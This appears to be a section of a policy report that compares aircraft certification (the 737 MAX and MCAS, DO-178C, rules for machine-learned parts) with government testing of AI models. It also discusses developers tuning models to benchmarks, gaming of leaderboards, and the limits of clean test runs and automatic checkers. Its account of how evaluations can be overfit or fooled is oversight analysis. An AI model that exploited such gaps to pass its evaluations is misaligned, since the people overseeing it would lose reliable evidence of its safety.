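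Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, demonstrated the effect with random numbers. They generated records with 10,000 attributes each and randomly assigned each record to one of two classes, so no method could truly predict the class more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed useful in both the training data and the held-out data. A classifier using 500 of these attributes appeared about 63 percent accurate on the held-out data. They proposed putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The program confirms the training result when it roughly matches the held-out result, gives a deliberately imprecise answer when it does not, and stops after too many mismatches.

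The more an authority tells a developer about the results, the more it reveals about its test. Suppose the test is secret and the authority answers only "pass" or "fail". After k answers, a developer following a fixed strategy can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different final models. If each bad model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, five answers can raise the chance of a false pass to at most 32 in 1,000. A list of failed questions would reveal far more. An authority can therefore test early without undermining its final test, as long as it keeps a separate set of questions for the end or says very little about the results.

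Evidence from AI benchmarks is mixed on how much tuning happens in practice. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new version of a set of test images that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the systems kept nearly the same ranking, and those that had gained most on the old images gained even more on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and that years of reuse had done little damage. Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a benchmark for language models. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percent, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The most capable models showed little sign of this.

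Commercial rivalry seems to make matters worse. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private variants on the Arena and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would on average be about two standard errors too high. When the researchers trained a model on more data from the Arena, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from about 24 to 50 percent, but its score on a general test of knowledge did not improve similarly. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including its account of how fairly they had treated different companies.

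The danger that developers will tune their products to the test does not explain why aviation authorities test late. The FAA publishes its tests, and manufacturers rehearse them. A company that tunes its wing until the aircraft passes the stall test has usually made an aircraft that stalls safely, because the test closely resembles a real stall. An AI evaluation more often covers a small sample of an enormous range of possible requests, and a developer can improve the answers in the sample without improving the rest. This gives an AI authority a reason, which the FAA mostly lacks, to keep some of its tests secret.

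### Interests other than profit

An authority with no commercial stake may still have a strong interest in the outcome. From 1958 to 1996, the law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Congress removed the duty to promote after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing all 110 people aboard. Congress had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors.

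*Regulatory capture* is economists' term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees. Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) made the classic argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribes, because the companies have most of the technical knowledge, regulators meet them every week, and some regulators will later want to work for them. Delegation makes the regulator more dependent on the companies, as critics of the FAA charged after the 737 MAX crashes. A regulator can also be too strict, since the public will blame it for a crash but hardly anyone will notice a safe and useful aircraft that was never built because certification cost too much.

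A regulator that tests late is especially exposed to pressure over dates. By then the company has spent its money, customers are waiting, and a refusal costs far more than an objection to an early plan would have. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers published corrections but defended their conclusion. The FAA refuses to promise certification dates, which protects its staff from some of this pressure, but not from pressure by Congress or the White House.

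A legally independent tester also needs money and staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office, calling much of its work "redundant" and "nonessential", CBS News reported. The office's authorised civilian positions fell to 30 the next month and had recovered only to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversaw dropped from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight.

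Some weapons may also avoid the office's oversight entirely. The Pentagon has a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on it (Military Times, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The office's staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The office later removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The director was still independent by law but now had fewer staff, and outsiders could see less of the office's results.

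A national authority for AI would face similar conflicts. Governments buy AI models for their own offices and armed forces, and many want their country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. Even an authority that owned no shares in any developer could work for a government that badly wanted a particular model to pass.

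## What did the 737 MAX show about relying on the manufacturer's evidence?

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after the usual sequence of tests, with Boeing's first and the FAA's near the end. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor led a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had analysed what would happen if MCAS failed, but only for an earlier and much weaker version than the one in the finished aircraft.

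### From individual designees to company units

American law lets the FAA delegate inspection and testing to qualified private persons. For a long time the agency relied on individual designees, such as a manufacturer's structural engineer with authority to approve certain calculations. The manufacturer paid the engineer's salary, but the FAA approved each designee, and designees reported directly to the agency.

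In 2005 the FAA introduced *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), under which it authorises a company rather than a person. The company sets up a unit of its own employees to make the findings, and the FAA supervises the unit. This puts the company's managers between the designees and the FAA. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing required members of its unit to try to settle problems internally first and to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

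The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel that the FAA convened after the second crash, had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. It counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised that unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers. They covered five families of Boeing airliner and also had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself.

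The FAA at first let the unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. The FAA initially kept the safety documents for MCAS but later delegated them too.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX was the latest version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so the aircraft risked failing the handling rules in tight turns at high speed. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that a pilot pulling the nose up would feel the resistance the rules require.

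Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. JATR thought it should have counted as novel, because it worked differently on the MAX and used the stabiliser for a purpose the rules did not cover. Boeing also had a financial reason to treat it as routine. It had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required extra simulator training. At a company meeting in 2013, participants heard that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training work.

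Boeing analysed MCAS failures when the software requirements were at Revision C, which confined the function to high speeds. Under aviation rules, the worse a failure's effects, the rarer it must be. Boeing classed the most serious MCAS failure it considered as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions. The system itself could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

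During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft handled unacceptably near the stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to deal with that too. The force on a tail surface varies with the square of the speed, so MCAS had to tilt the stabiliser further to have the same effect at low speed. Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

Revision D of the requirements added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update its safety assessment beyond Revision C, because it considered high speed the critical case. JATR found no documented analysis of risks or failures for either later version. The assessment therefore described a function that could move the tail less than a quarter as far as the one airlines received. The rule against changing an aircraft before its official tests did not prevent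 this, because an aircraft can match its current drawings even when its safety analysis is two revisions behind.

### What reached the FAA

Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff who took part in the flight tests knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

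Around the time of Revision D, Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA representative who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes to the system. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed therefore knew little about MCAS.

The FAA received the summary of Boeing's hazard analysis only at the Type Inspection Authorization, when official flight testing begins. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this "much too late" for the agency to influence the design. Boeing kept the underlying analysis, including its assumptions about pilots, in internal documents.

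### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS used only one at a time. If it had compared their readings, it could have detected a disagreement and switched itself off.

The rules for modified aircraft are part of the explanation, because they concentrate on the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, but they did affect MCAS. JATR recommended that certification also cover the effects of unchanged parts on changed ones.

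Boeing had analyzed sensor failures for the whole aircraft, but only for a single worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS, and it left out less extreme failures. Those can matter more because they are much more common. If each sensor fails independently once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, but the one that MCAS is using will fail 100,000 times as often.

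Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation. FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before responding, and Boeing treated the total as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it by

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A full activation of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

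JATR found no studies to support the guidance, whose three-second figure went back to at least 1968. Unlike airline pilots on an ordinary flight, test pilots know which fault is coming. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

MCAS could also start again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing assumed that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each one before the next. It did not check whether crews could still do this while dealing with everything else a false reading would set off in the cockpit, including airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column. No one designed a test of how well pilots would cope with MCAS.

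### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser with two switches. The captain later recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

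The next day a different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives this account, drawing on the Indonesian accident report.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling an uncontrolled stabiliser to the flight manual. It made its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 but never finalised its report on the review, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. On 10 March a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157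 people aboard.

Critics also blamed the airlines' maintenance and training. The House Transportation Committee acknowledged these concerns but pointed out that the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. The Ethiopian first officer had flown them for only 207. Boeing had argued for keeping older features partly because it assumed MAX pilots would be experienced on the previous model, but JATR noted that this officer had come directly to the MAX.

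### Too late, too much delegation or too few facts?

Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about MCAS is the best documented of the possible causes. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million, to settle a charge of defrauding the agency. But some FAA staff had the crucial fact and did not pass it to the colleagues who needed it, so withholding by Boeing cannot be the whole explanation. The agency also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). A regulator that does this will miss any danger the company underrates, even if the company is honest.

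The case against delegation rests mainly on the MCAS safety documents. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer. It also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on members of its unit. But it did not consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself, provided the authority stayed well informed. The documents that the FAA delegated described the old version of MCAS, and they would still have been out of date if the FAA had kept responsibility for them. An FAA engineer might still have noticed that MCAS depended on one sensor, which was dangerous enough to question in any version.

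To catch the fault in MCAS, the FAA had to be involved early enough to question the assumptions in the safety analysis, and stay involved long enough to learn that a change made during testing had invalidated them. A review that ended before the flight tests would have examined the 0.6-degree version, and might have reassured everyone. The official tests came late enough to cover the final version, but flights with working sensors would show MCAS doing what Boeing intended. JATR recommended that the FAA be involved early and that there be a way to send later design changes back through the safety analysis.

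The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. Politicians drew different lessons from the crashes. In the Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior House Republicans said that the process had rested on assumptions that now needed another look. Democratic staff wrote in the House committee's report that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the system was fundamentally flawed, and they accused the FAA of regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

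### The 2020 law and what followed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information early, also limits delegation. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate findings about it until the agency has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will respond. For the MAX, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second figure before delegating review of the MCAS papers. The FAA must also approve each person a company chooses for its unit, which restores part of the older system of individual designees. The law forbids the company's managers to interfere with those people's work.

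The FAA had cleared the MAX to fly again a month earlier. The conclusions in its review summary began with three faults: MCAS relied on a single sensor, could activate repeatedly and had too much control over the stabiliser. The redesigned function compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilot enough control to overcome it. The FAA also appointed a technical advisory board for the MAX, and has since appointed one for Boeing's 777X. According to a research guide from Union College, such a board checks whether the agency's own specialists have reviewed every major issue.

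Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the new review, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. In a 2021 audit, the inspector general made 14 recommendations and found that members of Boeing's unit were still not independent enough. The inspector general lists two of the recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule for modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs.

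Stricter certification has also been slow. The FAA approved the smallest version of the aircraft, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight. The new legal requirements significantly prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026).

Two and a half weeks earlier, on 17 July, the FAA had announced that it was giving Boeing back a different power, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, as Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month.

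From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks performing the final checks. According to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, their findings were similar, and the agency decided its inspectors could spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. By then it had raised the monthly production limit in steps to 47.

The July decision covers only the certificates for individual aircraft. It does not let Boeing approve its own designs, though headlines about the company "self-certifying" its jets can give that impression. The checks behind these certificates can catch a badly fitted panel, but they would not have caught the fault in MCAS, which was part of the approved design.

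## How are aircraft software and machine-learned parts certified when tests cannot prove enough?

Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit is a hundred times stricter than the one Boeing applied to MCAS, and no test programme is long enough to show that a system meets it. For software, the authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how the company built it, and they collect some of that evidence during development.

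### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When n is large, a system with a failure rate of about 3/n has a 5 percent chance of passing n trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a system passes all n trials, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n.

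The same rule applies to flight hours. On their own, 150 failure-free hours of function and reliability flying would show only that failures happen no more than about once every 50 hours. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the company would need three billion failure-free hours. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a fleet of 1,000 about 340 years.

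The billion-hour limit is less extreme than it sounds, because an airliner has many systems that must meet it and each could still fail. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a system that only just met the limit would have about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Companies make a program more reliable by fixing the faults they find, but the gains diminish, which makes it hard to prove high reliability from the trend. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that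 out by testing requires another long run of the program.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) extended the reliability trends of six experimental programs, assuming that each would continue perfectly until the program was reliable enough for a flight control system. Finding the last bug that programmers had to remove would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running the program.

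Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, in the hope that they will rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. A developer that uses one language model to check another should expect the same problem, especially if both learned from much of the same text.

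Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an assessor with no earlier opinion about a program should conclude from a clean test. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should give only even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be free of failures. To be confident after the same test that the system will run for a million hours without failing, the assessor must have largely believed this before the test began, and that belief has to rest on something other than testing.

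### Ten thousand clean runs of an AI model

If an AI model completes 10,000 test runs without a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. This might be acceptable if each failure is a wrongly formatted table, but not if it is usable instructions for making a pathogen.

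A developer can at least run such tests quickly, on many computers at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt then is whether each answer is checked correctly. If an automatic checker misses half of a model's failures, 10,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound on the failure rate of only 6 in 10,000.

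The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble real use. Ten thousand questions made from 50 templates are far from independent. If customers ask different kinds of questions from those in the test, the bound does not apply to their use. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the questions the tester draws from. A test of 10,000 questions has about a 90 percent chance of including none of these requests. If they make up 1 in 100 of a customer's questions, that customer will see a failure rate more than 30 times the bound.

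Some users will search for requests on which a safeguard fails. Ordinary aircraft certification tests involve nothing similar, because the weather an aircraft meets does not depend on what the tests left out.

### Evidence about how the software was built

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text under another number, and the FAA and EASA both accept the standard. Under DO-178C, a company must show that it developed and checked its software with a rigour that matches the harm a failure could do. It does not have to estimate how often the software will fail.

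The company first works out the worst effect a failure could have, which determines the software's level. Software must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly the tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in a decision must be shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision must go each way at least once |
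| C | Major | Every statement must run at least once |
| D | Minor | No requirement |
| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

Engineers derive the software requirements from the requirements for the whole system, then break them down until each is detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. At each step they record which requirement led to which piece of design or code, so that a reviewer can trace the links in both directions. They then write tests from the requirements, including tests of what happens when something goes wrong. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data among the conditions these tests cover.

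The coverage rules in the last column of the table help find code that no requirement explains. Suppose a program unlocks the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle. Level C needs only one test, with both conditions true, to run the line that unlocks the reversers. Level B also needs a test in which they stay locked. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheel condition false, and one with only the engine condition false. If the tests based on the requirements leave some code unexercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

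### The four audits

Reviewers from the authority, or designees acting for it, traditionally examine this work in four audits, which the industry calls *stages of involvement*:

1. The planning audit takes place when the company has written its plans but has done little of the work. Reviewers judge whether the software would meet the objectives of DO-178C if the company followed the plans.
2. The development audit takes place when roughly half of the requirements, design and code exist. Reviewers choose some requirements and trace them down to the code, then choose some code and trace it back up. They also check that engineers are following the plans.
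3. The verification audit takes place when roughly half of the testing is done. Reviewers look at whether the tests really check the requirements, whether the results support the company's conclusions, and how much of the code the tests have exercised.
4. The final audit takes place when the software is complete. Reviewers confirm that the company has dealt with earlier findings, that it can identify and rebuild the exact version it wants approved, and that any known faults it has left in are acceptable.

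For less critical software, or a company with a good record, the authority may do some of these reviews on paper or leave them to its designees.

The authority has good reasons to review some of the work before the final audit. A mistake in the plans will affect all the work that follows, so it is easiest to correct before that work begins. A reviewer can also see halfway through whether the requirements were written before the code, which is hard to reconstruct afterwards. If programmers wrote the code first and the requirements later to match it, the finished documents could look consistent, but the requirements would no longer be an independent check on the code.

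The reviewers do not help write the software, so these early visits do not make the authority a partner in development. The visits also do not replace the late flight tests.

Littlewood and Strigini were unconvinced by this approach. In their summary of DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, the authorities required a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted some other kind of evidence that was not sufficient. Some readers told them this was a caricature. Their main complaint in 2011 was that the industry had gathered little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. If a development method has succeeded on all of n projects, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is

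(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Eighteen successes out of 18 would therefore leave a 5 percent chance that the next product falls short, which is much too high for flight controls. The formula also assumes that the new project is like the old ones.

Other engineers argued that because nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, authorities are right to certify software without asking for such a demonstration. Some respected practitioners also told Littlewood and Strigini that putting probabilities on design faults tempts people to deceive themselves. Both points are fair, but they do not show that the recommended practices are enough.

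The 737 MAX exposed a different weakness. DO-178C is mainly meant to ensure that software meets its requirements. The MCAS software met them, but the requirements were unsafe. Requirements are supposed to be checked in the safety analysis for the whole aircraft, which was out of date for the 737 MAX.

### Why machine learning breaks the chain

Engineers can trace conventional aircraft code to requirements, but they cannot do the same for the weights that determine a neural network's behaviour. A company can still state what the network should do and check that a computer carries out its arithmetic correctly. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, concluded that existing software guidance is inadequate for machine-learned components because of this lack of traceability.

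Coverage rules also stop being useful for neural networks. Most tests of an ordinary program leave some branches unused, but nearly all of a network's arithmetic runs on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100 percent coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network will respond to other inputs.

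The FAA can assess a *learned* component, meaning one whose training ended before approval, as part of the aircraft's design, much as it assesses other software. The company may record data in service and use them to train a better version, but that version needs its own safety assurance before anyone flies with it. The pace of updates therefore depends on how quickly the company can produce the safety evidence for each new version.

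A *learning* component keeps changing in service and may be different from one flight to the next, so nobody can assess every version. The company would have to show that the learning process could never make the component unsafe, even when it learns from inaccurate or unusual data. The FAA treats this as a research problem and suggests that it may require new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. Its first approvals are for learned components only.

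EASA's approach to learned components is *learning assurance*, which extends the usual evidence about development to the data and the training. The company must show that its data are accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the conditions in which the system will work. It must keep separate data for the final test and estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs. It must also record how it produced each version, from the raw data to the finished weights. Companies usually train a network on powerful computers and run it on a much smaller computer in the aircraft, so they must show that converting the network for that computer has not made its behaviour worse.

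### The state of the rules in late 2026

EASA sets out its expectations in a series of concept papers, which guide early applicants but are not law. It sorts systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems may run with little or no human intervention. The first paper, in 2021, covered Level 1, and a second in March 2024 added Level 2. A proposed third issue, released in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds Level 3 and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Consultation on the proposal closed on 12 August.

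In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI rules in response to the European Union's AI Act. They set general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will fit the general standards into the rules for particular parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

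Engineers are also writing a joint standard that would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their committee's progress report, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

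The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It will not cover functions at Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's early guidance has the same limits. An airliner could therefore use an approved network to advise its pilots long before one could take over its flight controls.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, and then show that the model meets them. The properties include its expected error, how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs. With ordinary software, a reviewer can trace good development practice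 to particular lines of code. Good training practice is less closely connected to what the network does, so it makes sense for the FAA to want more direct evidence.

Until the standard and the rules are ready, companies have to agree on the evidence with the authority case by case, so they need to contact it early. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommended non-binding technical discussions with applicants "to avoid late surprises". It advised authorities to ask about the system's purpose, limits and data before discussing how they might approve it.

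### A network that recommends altitudes

Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft electronics, has been through this process with Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them. Collins replaced a computing-intensive calculation with a compact neural network. Collins and the FAA chose this function because a failure would have only minor effects, which put it at Level D. This let them work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at serious risk.

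Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its intended operating conditions. It explained how Collins had collected and selected the training data, which tools and settings it had used in training, and how well the finished network had met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in an *issue paper*, the FAA's usual document for settling new questions on a project. The network had to meet the same standard as ordinary software at its level. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. Cofer works for Collins, and the case is easy, but it shows that an authority and a company can agree on the evidence.

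Engineers call the stated conditions the *operational design domain*. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a neural network to help an aircraft land by finding the runway in pictures from a camera on its nose. The company might limit the system to daylight approaches within three nautical miles of a paved runway with standard markings, at descent angles between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees and in visibility of at least five kilometres. It would also specify the camera and how far the aircraft may tilt.

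The company can then check its data against the list. If it divides the conditions into five ranges of distance, five of descent angle, four positions of the sun, four kinds of weather and ten kinds of runway, there are

5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 10 = 4,000

combinations. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent pictures without an error would support a failure rate of at most 1 percent in one combination. All 4,000 would need 1.2 million pictures. Successive frames from the same approach are almost identical, so the company would have to fly or simulate a very large number of approaches. It should also test the network at airports that were not in the training data, or a high score might only show that the network had memorised them.

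A 1 percent error rate is far too high for landing an aircraft. The company could compare the network's answer with satellite navigation, require the same answer from several frames, and return control to the pilot whenever the conditions were not on the list. The rest of the aircraft can make up for a weak component, as long as engineers know when it is likely to fail.

### Why a general-purpose model has no such list

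EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant what task its system supports, what its operating limits are and what people should not use it for. The developer of a general-purpose language model would struggle to answer. Its customers may use the model to translate a contract, write software, discuss an illness or run computer commands, and they will find uses that the developer never considered. An input can be any text within the model's length limit, often with images and documents attached. Engineers can divide distance from a runway into ranges, but nobody knows how to divide all possible requests into groups so that success on a few requests in each group is good evidence of success on the rest.

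A language model's training data cannot supply the missing list of conditions. A company building a landing system first decides on the conditions and then collects pictures to cover them. The developer of a language model gathers as much useful text as it can, with no finite set of conditions to check it against. There is also often no agreed right answer for a language model. People can mark the edges of a runway in a photograph, but experts may disagree about whether an answer on chemistry reveals too much.

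A developer can write a much better list for a narrow product. If an insurer uses a model only to sort letters into 20 categories, the developer can describe the letters, collect a representative sample and measure the errors. Software around the model can reject any output that is not one of the 20 categories. This makes the product easier to certify, but the model keeps its other abilities, and anyone who gets access to it without those restrictions can use them.

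## When do governments examine AI models now?

American and British officials usually see a frontier model in the last few weeks before its release, and only because the developer has agreed. The European Union can test a model without the developer's agreement and order it off the market, but it does not require approval before release. In June 2026 the United States, which has no licensing law for AI, used export controls to force a developer to withdraw two models.

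### The American testing programme

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, but it cannot delay a release. The government pays CAISI's staff, who test the models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to defeat their safeguards.

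President Trump extended this cooperation on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*. The order has no such test for other dangers, so being unusually good at designing pathogens would not make a model covered.

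The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to *trusted partners*, organisations that get a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may get the model later than these partners, although some news reports describe the access period as 30 days before public release. The order provides no money of its own for the tests, and it rules out any interpretation that would make a licence or approval compulsory.

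The classified threshold determines which models the government asks to see, not which are safe to release, so a developer whose model crosses it still doesn't know what the model must do to pass. An aircraft manufacturer gets that information years earlier, in the certification basis.

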